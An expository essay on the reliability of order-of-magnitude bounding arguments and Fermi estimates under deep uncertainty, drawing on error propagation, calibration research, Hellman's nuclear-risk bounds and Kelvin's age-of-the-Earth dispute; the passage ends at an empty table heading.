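# When order-of-magnitude bounding arguments can be trusted under deep uncertainty

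## What a bounding argument is and what it has to get right

A bounding argument settles a decision by showing that a quantity lies above or below the threshold at which the decision would change, without estimating the quantity closely. An engineer who can show that a beam will carry at least twenty times its load does not need to know whether the true figure is thirty or eighty. Physicists, climate scientists, biosecurity researchers and people who try to judge the risks of artificial intelligence use such arguments, often because they cannot make a close estimate. The inputs are rough, often known only to within an order of magnitude (a factor of ten). Whether that is good enough depends on how the argument combines them and how far the result lies from the threshold.

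Many of these arguments begin with a Fermi estimate, a rough estimate made by splitting a quantity into factors, guessing each one and multiplying the guesses. The method is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who dropped scraps of paper into the blast wave of the first atomic bomb test and estimated its power at 10 kilotons of TNT. The true figure was 20 kilotons, as Luke Muehlhauser recounts in *Fermi Estimates*, a guide for beginners.

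The usual classroom example is to estimate how many piano tuners work in Chicago. The philosophers Linnemann and Azhar (2024), in *Better permissible guesses*, start from 3 million inhabitants and four people to a household, which gives 750,000 households. If one household in 50 has a piano, there are 15,000 pianos, and at three tunings each, they need 45,000 a year. A tuner who does three a day on 150 days a year does 450. Dividing 45,000 by 450 gives 100 tuners.

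### Estimates, bounds and decisions

The answer of 100 is a point estimate, a single best guess that may be too high or too low. Linnemann and Azhar don't think anyone should commit to exactly 100. They think a reasonable guesser might settle on "anywhere between 50 and 200", and a cautious one might keep to the range of 10 to 10,000 that seemed safe before any multiplying.

An upper bound is a value that, according to some argument, the quantity does not exceed; a lower bound is a value that it does not fall below. To put an upper bound on the number of piano tuners in Chicago, one sets every input to the limit that makes the answer larger. Suppose that households have at least two people on average, that no more than one in ten has a piano, that owners have their pianos tuned at most four times a year, and that a working tuner does at least 200 tunings a year. The result is 3,000. If all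 four limits hold, the true number of tuners cannot be higher than this, though nobody would offer 3,000 as a guess at it.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) distinguishes bounding estimates of exposure from "high end" estimates. A bounding estimate is higher than the exposure of the most exposed person in the population, or lower than that of the least exposed. With an upper bound, an assessor can state that a risk is "not greater than" some value. A high end estimate is meant to be a plausible figure for the people at the upper end of the range. EPA (2015) tells assessors not to present a bounding estimate as a high end estimate, because an upper bound is deliberately too high.

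Suppose a firm wants to open a shop for piano tuners' tools in Chicago and needs 10,000 customers to survive. That number is its decision threshold, the level at which the right decision changes. The upper bound of 3,000 is enough to reject the plan, so the firm does not need to find out whether the city has 80 tuners or 300. The margin is the factor that separates a bound or an estimate from the threshold. Here it is 100 for the point estimate and a little over 3 for the bound. The bound is still the better basis for the decision, if its inputs are sound, because it already allows for the errors in them. A genuine bound therefore needs only to fall on the right side of the threshold, while an estimate needs a margin larger than its own error.

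In risk analysis this often works. Ferson and Tucker (2006) point out in *Sensitivity in Risk Analyses with Uncertain Numbers* that if the upper bound on a risk lies below the level of concern, no further study is necessary, and that if the lower bound lies above it, the decision is just as clear. They report that such clear results are "surprisingly common", even where the inputs are so uncertain that a clear answer seemed unlikely. The effort saved can go to cases where the bounds straddle the level of concern. Similarly, EPA's *Exposure Assessment Tools by Tiers and Types* has assessors ask after each round of analysis whether the level of detail is good enough for the purpose, and refine the figures only if it is not.

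### Deep uncertainty and hidden precision

Bounds are most appealing under deep uncertainty, when people cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities of its inputs, or both. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the policy research organisation RAND, also includes disagreement about how to value the possible outcomes. Two people who accept the same bound on a risk may still disagree about the decision because they tolerate different levels of risk and so set different thresholds. They will agree only if the margin is wide enough to cover both thresholds.

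Disagreement about probabilities is easier to handle than disagreement about the model. Someone who cannot say how likely each value of an input is may still be able to say that it lies between 2 and 20, which is all a bound requires. But generous limits on the inputs do not correct a formula that leaves something out. The upper bound of 3,000 tuners is based only on pianos in homes. Chicago's schools, churches and concert halls have pianos too, so strictly speaking 3,000 bounds the number of tuners whom households could keep in work. The omission is unlikely to matter here, but that judgement rests on knowledge of Chicago rather than on the arithmetic.

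A bounding argument can also have hidden precision, meaning that its conclusion depends on knowing an input more precisely than the stated uncertainty allows. For example, an analyst may describe every figure as accurate "within a factor of ten or so" but reach a conclusion that would reverse if one figure were off by a factor of three. To check for this, the analyst can work out how far each input would have to move to change the decision, and compare that with how uncertain the input is.

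### How errors grow in a product

Rough estimates are mostly products, and the behaviour of errors in a product is easiest to see in logarithms. If X is the product of n factors, then

log X = log x₁ + log x₂ + … + log xₙ

so an error by a factor of 3 in any input shifts the total by the same amount, log 3, however large or small the input is. When the errors are independent of one another, some push the total up and others push it down, and they partly cancel. Their variances (the squares of their standard errors, σ) add, which gives the total a standard error of

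σ = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²)

For n equally uncertain factors this comes to √n times the standard error of one.

Suppose an estimate is the product of five factors, each uncertain by a factor of 3. If 3 is the largest possible error in each factor, the product could be off by as much as 3⁵, or 243, if all five errors go in the same direction. If 3 is instead one standard error, so that the truth lies within a factor of 3 of the guess about two times in three, and the errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of 3 to the power √5, or about 12.

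A margin of 1,000 is well above the worst-case error of 243, but a margin of 50 is too small to cover it. Although 50 is about four times the typical error, the truth would lie beyond it about one time in eighteen even if the errors were independent. The chance is higher when the errors are correlated, meaning that they tend to go the same way and add up instead of cancelling. The table gives the chance that the true value lies past the threshold when 3 is one standard error for each factor and the errors follow a normal distribution on the logarithmic scale.

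| Errors in the five factors | Typical error of the product | Chance of being wrong, margin of 50 | Chance of being wrong, margin of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | factor of 12 | 6% | 0.25% |
| Correlation of 0.5 between each pair | factor of 70 | 18% | 5% |
| Fully correlated | factor of 243 | 24% | 10% |

The wide margin fails about forty times as often when the guesses are fully correlated as when they are independent. So anyone who claims that five rough guesses are safe because the margin is 1,000 is also assuming, usually without saying so, that the guesses do not share a bias.

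The errors in these guesses often share a cause, since the same person makes all the guesses. Someone who pictures Chicago as more musical than it is will set both the share of homes with pianos and the number of tunings too high. Linnemann and Azhar look at a milder case, the link between the size of a city and the size of its households (young single people move in, families move out), and judge it small enough to ignore when only the order of magnitude matters. That seems right for piano tuners, but it is much less clear for a chain of guesses about an unfamiliar technology, where general optimism or pessimism can bias every guess.

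Independent errors in the factors of a Fermi estimate only partly cancel, so the total error grows with the number of factors. Five independent errors of equal size add up, on a logarithmic scale, to 2.2 times one of them, rather than five times. Splitting a problem into more factors therefore doesn't by itself make the answer more reliable, though people who teach Fermi estimation often say it does. Muehlhauser, for example, writes that errors in the pieces "should roughly cancel out, especially when there are many pieces". An extra factor helps only if it makes the remaining ones so much easier to guess that the total error falls.

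His two attempts to estimate how many new cars are sold in the United States each year show how much one bad guess can distort an estimate. In one, he multiplied sales per dealership, dealerships per town, towns per county and the number of counties, and got just over a billion cars, which he immediately rejected. In the other, he started from the population, assumed that a third of Americans own cars and that one owner in 20 buys a new car in a given year, and got 5 million. He then looked up the figure for 2009, which was 5.5 million. Most of the error in the first estimate came from guessing that each of 2,500 counties had 300 towns of at least 10,000 people, which would require 7.5 billion Americans. An upper bound would have exposed the mistake, because 300 million people can fill at most 30,000 such towns, or 12 per county.

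Splitting an estimate into parts helps when the guesser knows the parts better than the whole. The essay *The statistical basis of Fermi estimates* (2021) tests this by comparing the squared width of the direct guess, in powers of ten, with the sum of the squared widths of the parts. The split is worth making if the sum is smaller. In the essay's example, a direct guess that Chile has between 1 million and 100 million people spans two powers of ten, for a squared width of 4. The alternative is to guess that Chile has between 5 and 30 regions (a squared width of 0.6), with between 500,000 and 5 million people in each (a squared width of 1). The sum is only 1.6, so the split is worth making. The middle of the resulting range is 19 million, close to the true figure of about 18 million. This is partly luck, because the guess for the number of regions was too low and the guess for people per region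 was too high, so the errors offset each other. By the same test, splitting an estimate into five factors, each uncertain by a factor of 3, is better than a direct guess only if the direct guess is uncertain by more than a factor of 12. Experiments are needed to find out how uncertain people's direct guesses really are.

### How bounds combine

True bounds can be combined more reliably than guesses. If a is at least 2 and b is at least 5, then ab is at least 10, whether or not a and b are related and whatever probabilities anyone assigns to their values. For positive factors, multiplying lower bounds gives a lower bound on the product, and multiplying upper bounds gives an upper bound. Dividing by a factor reverses which bound is needed, so a lower bound on the number of tuners requires an upper bound on how many tunings each tuner can do.

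Ferson and Tucker recommend working with bounds largely because bounds require no assumptions about correlation, and their methods extend this advantage from single numbers to whole probability distributions. The drawback is that bounds can be wider than necessary, because they allow for combinations of inputs that could never occur. Suppose that p lies between 0.1 and 0.9 and the formula is p(1 − p). Bounding the two factors separately gives a range from 0.01 to 0.81, although the expression can only take values from 0.09 to 0.25, because p must have the same value in both factors. The wider range is still correct, but it is less likely to fall entirely on one side of a threshold. Ferson and Tucker warn that the tightest possible range can be hard to compute in large models with many repeated variables.

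A product of best guesses is not a bound, even if it is called "conservative". If each guess is as likely to be too high as too low, roughly the same is true of the product. Multiplying four true lower bounds by one best guess does not give a lower bound either. The product will be too low if the guess is about right, but it may be too high if the guess is much too high.

A figure that its author is, say, 90 percent sure of falls between a guess and a strict bound. The product of five such lower bounds is guaranteed only a 50 percent chance of being a lower bound itself, because each of the five has a 10 percent chance of failing and the failures may occur in different cases. If the errors are independent and normally distributed on the logarithmic scale, slack in some factors will nearly always cover a failure in another, and the product holds more than 99 percent of the time. The actual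 probability depends on how the errors are related, which people under deep uncertainty tend not to know.

### Physical quantities and probabilities

Many physical quantities have limits that hold however little else we know. A process cannot use more energy than its sources supply, a country's towns cannot hold more people than the country does, and a piano tuner cannot work more than 24 hours in a day.

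A probability cannot exceed 1, but it can be arbitrarily close to 0, so a useful lower bound requires evidence. Without it, one in a hundred, one in a million and one in a trillion all remain possible. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the engineer Martin Hellman compares two possible figures for the yearly risk that nuclear deterrence fails and a major nuclear war follows. At 1 in 100,000,000, about the rate at which asteroids large enough to cause extinction hit the Earth, the risk would be acceptable. At 1 percent, a child born today would more likely than not live to see such a war. Because the two figures differ by a factor of a million, he argues, an estimate accurate to within one or two orders of magnitude can still settle the policy question.

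Hellman's own bounds show that one end of a range can be better supported than the other. He reasons that the yearly risk is probably below 10 percent because the world has come through 66 years of deterrence without a nuclear war. At 10 percent a year, the chance of 66 years without one is about one in a thousand, ignoring the fact that only survivors can observe such a record. The same record can't support a lower bound, since 66 years without a war are what one would expect at any risk from a few tenths of a percent down to zero. Hellman bases his lower bound on crises instead. There has been one major crisis in that time, over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, so a thousand years would bring about fifteen, and he thinks it likely that at least one of them would end in nuclear war. He concludes that 0.1 percent a year is likely to be a lower bound. But one crisis in 66 years yields 0.1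 percent only if each crisis has about a 7 percent chance of ending in war, so the bound is only as reliable as that judgement about the danger of a single historical episode.

A probability estimate that leaves something out can still be a valid bound. If a disaster requires several steps in a row, leaving out a step gives an upper bound, since no step has a probability above 1. Leaving out one of several ways the disaster could happen gives a lower bound. These results hold only if the remaining probabilities are themselves upper bounds in the first case and lower bounds in the second.

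### Two arguments that a risk is at least so large

The single-route argument rests on the rule about missing routes. Someone estimates the probability of harm by one route and points out that every other route can only raise the total. The logic is sound, and with good data the argument is very strong. Muehlhauser mentions that anyone who estimated teenage deaths by counting suicides would go badly wrong, because accidents kill more teenagers. The suicide count is still a reliable lower bound on teenage deaths.

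Hellman's first analysis of nuclear war, from 2008, is a single-route argument with softer inputs. He considered only crises over Cuba and called the result a lower bound because nuclear war can also start in other ways. Hellman (2012), in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a handout for a Stanford course, explains the steps. Three events in 50 years could have set off a Cuban crisis, or 6 percent a year. One of the three did, which lowers the figure to 2 percent a year. He put the chance that such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10 to 50 percent. His total for full-scale war was 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year, which implies a 10 to 50 percent chance that a first use grows into full-scale war.

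The 0.02 percent figure may not be a lower bound, because some of the inputs along the Cuban route are best guesses. Restricting the estimate to Cuba does push it down, as Hellman says. But President Kennedy put the odds of war in 1962 at between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, thought them about one in a hundred. Hellman had good reason to set Bundy's figure aside, because the president's advisers did not know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, and gave little thought to the possibility that Soviet troops on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons. Still, using Bundy's 1 percent instead of 10 percent lowers the low end to 0.002 percent.

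Whether that matters depends on the threshold, and Hellman offers two. Designers of modern nuclear power plants aim for at most one catastrophic failure in a million years of operation. A risk of 0.02 percent a year is 200 times that limit, and even 0.002 percent is 20 times it. Hellman also suspects that most people would refuse a risk of nuclear war above one in 10,000 a year. That limit is only half of 0.02 percent, and Bundy's figure puts the risk below it. The argument is therefore robust for the first threshold, but for the second it needs a more precise estimate than it appears to. The routes to war it leaves out may well make up the difference, but saying how much they add would require estimating them, which using a single route was supposed to make unnecessary.

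The argument from ignorance sets a lower bound on a risk without describing how the event could happen. Giving an event a probability of one in a million means being almost certain that it will not happen, and that much certainty requires a long record or a well-tested theory. According to the argument, people who have neither cannot justify so low a number, so the risk must be at least some moderate figure, such as 1 percent. The argument has some force, because a calculation that yields a tiny risk could always be wrong, and the chance that it is wrong is seldom tiny.

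The last step is the weak one, because ignorance alone doesn't justify going from "more than one in a million" to "at least one in a hundred," a gap of four orders of magnitude. Ignorance can even justify a low number. Someone who knows only that a lottery has a million tickets should give any particular ticket a one-in-a-million chance. A floor of 1 percent also can't apply to everything that people understand poorly, because at most a hundred mutually exclusive outcomes can each have a probability of 1 percent. Anyone who applies the floor to one outcome therefore needs a reason for choosing that outcome.

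The argument from ignorance is also in tension with how bounds ordinarily work, because it raises the lower bound when we know less. In interval calculations such as Ferson and Tucker's, knowing less widens the range and reduces the lower bound. Complete ignorance about a probability leaves the range from 0 to 1, which, as Hellman remarks, "conveys no information". The two can be reconciled if the lower bound in the argument from ignorance is a weighted average over rival views of the world. Someone who gives at least a 10 percent chance to a view on which the risk is at least 10 percent must put the overall risk at 1 percent or more, however small the risk is on every other view. This reasoning is valid, but it is again a single-route argument, with the pessimistic view as the route, and both the chance given to that view and the risk on it have to be genuine lower bounds.

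## How accurate rough estimates are when they can be checked

Psychologists test how accurate people's rough guesses are by asking for quantities that an almanac lists. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) collected 1,078 estimates on ten problems from 280 people who had answered advertisements in the University of Oregon's daily newspaper. The researchers randomly assigned people to guess either an answer directly or the parts of a formula that the researchers had written.

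The researchers scored each guess by its error ratio, the factor by which it missed the truth, so a guess ten times too high and one ten times too low both score 10. The table gives the geometric mean of these ratios, which is an average taken on the logarithmic scale.

| Problem | Correct answer | Error of direct guesses | Error of split guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
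| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of the magazine TV Guide | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20 | 16 |
| Auto accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's pants made per year | 124 million | 17 | 10 |
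| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |

MacGregor and Armstrong predicted that splitting would help with very large, unfamiliar numbers, and it did on five of the six. They report that it cut the median error by a factor of about 20, but that figure is misleading because it is the median difference between the errors without and with splitting (34 minus 1.7, 93 minus 1.9 and so on), not a ratio. The median error on these six problems fell from a factor of about 27 to about 8.5, a roughly threefold improvement. On three of the six, people who split the problem were still typically off by a factor of ten or more.

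The most striking result, for auto accidents, seems a little overstated. According to the quartiles in the same paper, a quarter of the people who split that problem estimated 1.2 million accidents or fewer, which is at least 20 times too low. Those people alone would push the average error above 2. Even so, the improvement on 93 is very large.

On the four problems with small answers, splitting helped only with the coin. It made the error almost ten times larger for Argentine immigrants, and the other two differences could have been due to chance. MacGregor and Armstrong found much the same pattern when they reanalysed two earlier experiments. Splitting reduced the error on all nine problems with large and uncertain answers. In one set of six, the error fell from a factor of 99 to a factor of 3. On five problems with smaller answers that people largely agreed on, splitting raised the error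 from a factor of 1.8 to 2.3.

### Why splitting helps with some questions and hurts with others

MacGregor and Armstrong give three conditions for splitting an estimate into parts. The answer should be hard to guess directly, people should be able to guess each part with a smaller relative error than the whole, and the errors in the parts should not be strongly correlated.

The question about Argentine immigrants failed the conditions on the parts and on correlation. People's guesses for each part were spread as widely as their direct guesses for the whole, so multiplying the parts could only add error. The middle half of the direct guesses ran from 2,000 to 20,000 immigrants a year. Among people who split the question using the formula, it ran from 4,000 to 550,000, so at least three quarters of them guessed too high. The wheat question met all three conditions, and splitting it reduced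 the error from 46 to 6.9.

Very large numbers are a special case because people have little feel for them. MacGregor and Armstrong give the example of an earlier paper by Armstrong, which misprinted the number of cards people had sent to a Philadelphia radio station for a chewing gum contest as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million. Nobody caught the error in proofreading, and other papers repeated the figure without question, though it would have meant about 300 cards from every American.

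In a bounding argument, the direction of the errors in such guesses matters as much as their size. More than three quarters of the direct guesses for men's pants were too low, but when people split the problem into parts, nearly three quarters of the results were too high. Splitting replaced one shared bias with another, so it would have been wrong to treat the errors as independent in either case.

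Close agreement among guesses did not mean they were accurate either. Of the six large problems, people who guessed directly agreed most closely about auto accidents, which also had the largest error. The middle half of their guesses fell between 100,000 and 1.5 million, but the true number was 24 million.

### Splitting a problem in a group

Averaging many guesses cancels independent errors but not a shared bias. A group can also reach a new answer by reasoning together. *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in three online studies in Argentina.

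In the first study, 500 people answered eight general-knowledge questions alone, then discussed four of the questions in four-person chatrooms. One group estimated the number of steps inside the Buenos Aires Obelisk. Its members guessed that the monument was 70 metres tall, compared it to a 20-floor building, raised their guess from 10 steps per floor to 15, and settled on 250. The true number is 206. Groups that relied more on this kind of reasoning made smaller errors, but the correlation was weak (−0.20), and the groups had chosen their own methods.

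The second study was a randomised comparison with 240 people in 60 groups. In a short video, half of the groups were instructed to split each problem into parts, and the others to share their initial guesses and combine them. The groups that split the problems had smaller errors on average, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.26, p = 0.04). If the errors are roughly normal, an answer from one of these groups would be more accurate than an answer from a group that combined guesses about 57 percent of the time. The advantage is small, and the evidence for it is not strong.

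The study by Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also provides little evidence about very large errors. It measured error relative to the spread of answers to each question and discarded answers too far from the median. This is reasonable for comparing typical accuracy across questions, but bounding arguments fail because of the occasional estimate that is off by a factor of 50, and the method removes such estimates.

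In the third study, all 160 participants were told to break the problems into parts, half of them working in groups of four and half alone. People in groups improved on their first guesses by 0.69 standard deviations, and people working alone improved by 0.28. Since everyone used the same method, the difference measures the effect of working in a group. People in groups used many more phrases such as "too much" or "too little", and people whose discussions contained more of these phrases made smaller errors afterwards. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues suggest that group members catch one another's mistakes in the intermediate steps. If they are right, one benefit of writing out the factors is that other people can object to them more easily than to a single number.

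### How often the truth falls outside a stated range

Bounding arguments depend on ranges more than on best guesses, and people tend to make their ranges too narrow. In an early study, Alpert and Raiffa asked people for ranges that should contain the true value half the time. Only a third of the true values fell inside the ranges, according to a passage quoted in *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025).

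Wide ranges miss the true value more often than people claim. A 98 percent range should miss it one time in 50. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) reports that typically 20 to 45 percent of true values fall outside such ranges, for experts as well as lay people.

Suppose an analyst takes the upper ends of five such ranges as upper bounds and multiplies them. The true value should exceed each bound 1 percent of the time. If the misses are split evenly between the two ends of the ranges, it exceeds each bound 10 to 22 percent of the time. If the failures are also independent, the chance that at least one of the five bounds fails is between 41 and 72 percent. The product may still be a valid upper bound, but the analyst cannot say that every input is at its limit.

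Physical measurements show a milder form of the same problem. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2002, first published in 1986) compared old measurements of quantities such as the speed of light with later, better ones. The new value should lie more than 2.3 of the old standard deviations from the old value 2 percent of the time, but it did so in roughly 10 to 40 percent of cases. For example, Robert Millikan's 1912 value for the charge of the electron was off by three standard deviations because he had used a faulty figure for the viscosity of air.

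Millikan's error was only 0.6 percent, far too small to affect an argument about orders of magnitude. But the error bars implied too low a chance of an error several times larger than the stated uncertainty. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) examined this problem in 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and other fields. Among pairs of measurements of physical constants, 14 percent disagreed by more than three standard uncertainties, compared with the 0.27 percent expected under a normal distribution. Newton's gravitational constant, which is hard to measure, accounts for part of the excess, but every field had far more large disagreements than expected.

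Bailey found that the disagreements fit a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavy tails, usually with two or three degrees of freedom. The chance of an error falls much more slowly with its size than it does in a normal distribution. If the error in the earlier product of five independent factors had the tails of a Student-t distribution with two degrees of freedom, on the same scale, the margin of 1,000 would fail about 5 percent of the time instead of 0.25 percent. Nobody has shown that errors in Fermi estimates follow this curve, but the measurements are a reason to distrust very small failure rates calculated from a normal distribution.

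Forecasts of social quantities have been worse than measurements. Hammitt and Shlyakhter discuss nearly 400 projections of US energy demand in 1990, made between 1983 and 1987. The forecasters gave low and high values without saying how likely the truth was to fall between them. If these values are treated as one standard deviation below and above the estimate, the curve that best fits the errors puts nearly half of the outcomes more than two standard deviations away, compared with an expected 5 percent. The later forecasts were more accurate but had narrower ranges, so they were just as overconfident.

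Weather forecasters are the standard exception. Their probabilities of rain agree quite well with how often it rains, which Hammitt and Shlyakhter attribute to long practice on similar events with quick feedback. Physicians' estimates of their patients' chances of survival are also reasonably good, even though physicians don't routinely put numbers on them.

### Expert error on quantities and on probabilities

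Some bounding arguments multiply physical quantities such as masses, energies or speeds, and others multiply probabilities, which experts appear to be considerably worse at estimating. In *A Meta-Data Informed Comparison of Expert Judgment Reliability*, Mosleh and Feldman (2016) collected 6,635 estimates whose true values later became known, on subjects from volcanoes and dams to nuclear technology and information security, and compared those of physical quantities with those of probabilities and frequencies.

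| | Physical quantities | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Off by a factor of 2 or more | 31% | nearly 50% |
| Off by a factor of 10 or more | 8% | 20% |
| Error that 90% of estimates stay within | factor of 7.3 | factor of 40 |
| Range that holds the truth 90% of the time | 0.165 to 9.84 times the estimate | 0.02 to 36 times the estimate |

The last row implies that for the truth to have only about a 5 percent chance of exceeding a threshold, the threshold must be about 10 times the estimate for a physical quantity and 36 times the estimate for a probability. These margins cover only the error in one expert's estimate of one number, so an argument that multiplies several such estimates needs a larger margin.

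A probability can't exceed 1, so Mosleh and Feldman also compared probabilities with only those physical quantities whose values were below 1. Tenfold errors were still more common for probabilities (19 percent) than for physical quantities (11 percent). In a dissertation on the same data, *A Meta-Data Informed Expert Judgment Aggregation and Calibration Technique*, Feldman (2016) showed that the gap remained when several experts' estimates were combined.

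Even so, the exact ratios may not be reliable. The collection has 1,721 records of physical quantities but only 67 of probabilities. All but one of the 67 came from a database at Delft University of Technology, while about two thirds of the physical records came from the University of Maryland, whose sources included graduate course work. Some of the gap may therefore be due to differences in who made the estimates and what they were asked.

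Experts did worst on rare events. When the true probability was around 1 in 100,000, they missed it by a factor of ten nearly 60 percent of the time, and they were more likely to overestimate than underestimate. But an analyst given an expert's estimate of one in a million can't tell from this result whether to raise or lower it, because the analyst doesn't know the true probability. Noisy estimates of very small probabilities tend to be too high, but for the same reason the smallest estimates in a collection are often too low.

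### Questions whose answers nobody can look up

Researchers can score a guess only if someone has already measured or counted the answer, or soon will. That excludes many of the questions people use bounding arguments for. MacGregor and Armstrong also made the task easier by supplying the formulas, so their participants could get the inputs wrong but could not leave out a factor or choose a mistaken model. Those may be the larger errors under deep uncertainty, and the experiment could not measure them. On the other hand, the participants were members of the public working from memory. Someone who spends months on an estimate and looks up what is known should do better on the inputs.

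Probability estimates for single events are harder to check. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a survey from October 2005 in which experts estimated how likely the bird flu virus H5N1 was to begin spreading efficiently between people within three years. The virus did not, which fits an estimate of 1 percent better than one of 60 percent but refutes neither. The energy forecasters could be scored because they made hundreds of forecasts. There will never be a set of past outcomes for scoring survey answers about human extinction.

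Even a long list of forecasts is hard to score if the events share a cause. Suppose an engineer gives each of 20 dams a 10 percent chance of failing because they all rely on one untested theory that has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. Either none or all of the dams will fail, so the failure rate won't match 10 percent even if the estimate was sensible. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) proved more generally that people who get no feedback on outcomes along the way should expect their probabilities to match the frequencies only if they regard the events as independent. Kadane and Lichtenstein still thought the many findings of overconfidence were probably sound, but they doubted that training people to be well calibrated was worth the effort.

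## Three physics calculations: the age of the Earth, the critical mass of uranium and the ignition of the atmosphere

Three famous physics calculations concern the age of the Earth, the amount of uranium needed for an atomic bomb, and the danger that such a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Unlike in the almanac experiments, the model was in doubt as well as the inputs, and later work settled the answers.

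### Kelvin's upper bound on the age of the Earth

Early in the 19th century, most geologists accepted that the Earth's age was unlimited. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, thought the laws of heat ruled this out and used them to calculate an upper bound on its age. The geophysicists Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter reconstruct his argument in *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (American Scientist, 2007).

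Kelvin assumed that the Earth began as a molten body at the same temperature throughout, turned solid, and has been losing heat through its surface ever since. Heat moves through a solid by conduction, which is slow over long distances, because the time it needs grows with the square of the distance. In 100 million years conduction cools only about the outer 100 kilometres. As the cooled layer thickens, the temperature rises more gently with depth, so the temperature gradient near the surface can serve as a clock. If the rock started out T degrees hotter than the surface, the gradient today is G, and κ is the thermal diffusivity (a measure of how fast heat spreads through rock), the age is

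t = T² / (πκG²)

Kelvin took T to be about 3,900°C, from experiments on melting rock, and G to be about 36°C per kilometre, a middle value among measurements from several parts of the world. With a diffusivity of about 1.2 square millimetres per second, the formula gives 100 million years. Kelvin allowed for errors in the gradient and in the thermal conductivity of rock, and gave a range of 24 million to 400 million years. He later lowered his estimate to about 20 million. By the end of the nineteenth century, according to *The Age of the Earth in the Twentieth Century* (2007), his upper limit was only 20 or 30 million years.

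The threshold in this dispute was the amount of time geologists needed for their explanations. In 1867 Kelvin asked the Scottish geologist Andrew Ramsay whether geological history had run for a billion years. Ramsay said it certainly had, and he accepted ten billion as well. Kelvin's bound excluded both figures. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, so Ramsay was right to accept one billion years but wrong to accept ten. Kelvin's highest bound was too low by a factor of 11, and his final one by a factor of 150 or more.

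Kelvin was right, though, to reject the doctrine that the Earth's age was unlimited. England, Molnar and Richter credit the dispute with persuading geologists that the age was finite and that they should estimate it numerically. They add that the geologists' own estimates were often at least as wrong as Kelvin's.

Kelvin became more confident in his age for the Earth because a separate calculation about the Sun agreed well with it. The only plausible source of the Sun's energy then known was gravity, which had released heat as the Sun's matter fell together. At the present rate, that supply could have lasted no more than 100 million years. But the Sun runs on nuclear fusion, which nobody had discovered yet. Both calculations were wrong, for different reasons, even though they agreed.

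None of Kelvin's measured inputs was far off. With modern values, his formula gives 24 million to 96 million years. To give 4.5 billion years, it would need a temperature gradient of about 5°C per kilometre, nearly seven times lower than his central value, and the lowest measurement he quoted was about 17°C per kilometre. Because the mistake was in the formula, anyone who checked for hidden precision by asking how far each input would have to move would have found the argument robust.

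### Perry's objection and the missing radioactivity

John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant, found the mistake in 1894. After failing to persuade Kelvin in private, he published his objection in Nature in 1895. Perry proposed that heat moves much more easily deep inside the Earth than near the surface. If the interior can flow, hot material rises and cooler material sinks (convection), which keeps bringing heat from great depth to the bottom of a thin solid skin. The skin stops thickening, and the gradient stays high for far longer than Kelvin's formula allows. Perry found that with a solid skin 50 kilometres thick over a freely convecting interior, the measured gradients fitted any age up to 2 or 3 billion years.

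Kelvin treated the Earth as a solid because studies of its tides had shown him that at least the outer 1,500 kilometres are as rigid as steel. Perry answered that rock could be rigid over short times and still flow over a billion years. He alluded to cobbler's wax, which Kelvin himself used in a demonstration. Bullets placed on top of the wax seemed to stay put but sank to the bottom within a year.

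Kelvin did not address this point. In his reply, *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, he denied that rock conducts heat better when it is hotter, and wrote that Perry's case was "chiefly founded" on that assumption. Perry had offered this assumption as one way for heat to move more easily at depth, but convection did not depend on it.

Kelvin could have derived a sound upper bound on the Earth's age from the conservation of energy alone. The Earth has a mass of 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, and a kilogram of rock releases about 1,000 joules for each degree it cools. Cooling by 3,900 degrees would therefore release about 2.3 × 10³¹ joules. The Earth now loses about 4 × 10¹³ joules a second, so this heat would last some 18 billion years at the present rate. A cooling planet lost heat faster in the past, so without another source of heat the Earth must be younger than that. This bound rules out an unlimited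 age and is consistent with the actual age of 4.5 billion years. Kelvin's limit was much lower, at 400 million years, because he assumed that the deep heat could not escape.

Most accounts instead attribute Kelvin's error to his omission of radioactive heat. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that radioactive decay releases heat, and Ernest Rutherford soon argued that this overturned Kelvin's result. But England, Molnar and Richter argue in American Scientist that adding this heat to Kelvin's model would have changed his answer very little.

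Including radioactive heat in Kelvin's model changes his estimate of the Earth's age only slightly. Radioactivity inside the Earth produces about 2 × 10¹³ watts, half the heat the planet now loses. But this heat arises throughout a mantle 2,900 kilometres thick. In Kelvin's model, only the outer 100 kilometres have had time to deliver any of it to the surface. That layer holds about 5 percent of the mantle's volume. If the radioactivity is evenly spread, the layer contributes only 2 or 3 percent of the heat loss, and correcting for that raises Kelvin's estimate by about 5 percent.

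Radioactive elements, however, are concentrated in the continental crust, where people measured the gradients. England, Molnar and Richter report that a careful calculation with a realistic distribution leads to the same conclusion, and so does a cruder check. If radioactivity in the crust supplied half of the measured gradient, halving G in Kelvin's formula would multiply the age by four, which is still far too little.

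| Calculation | Age of the Earth |
|---|---|
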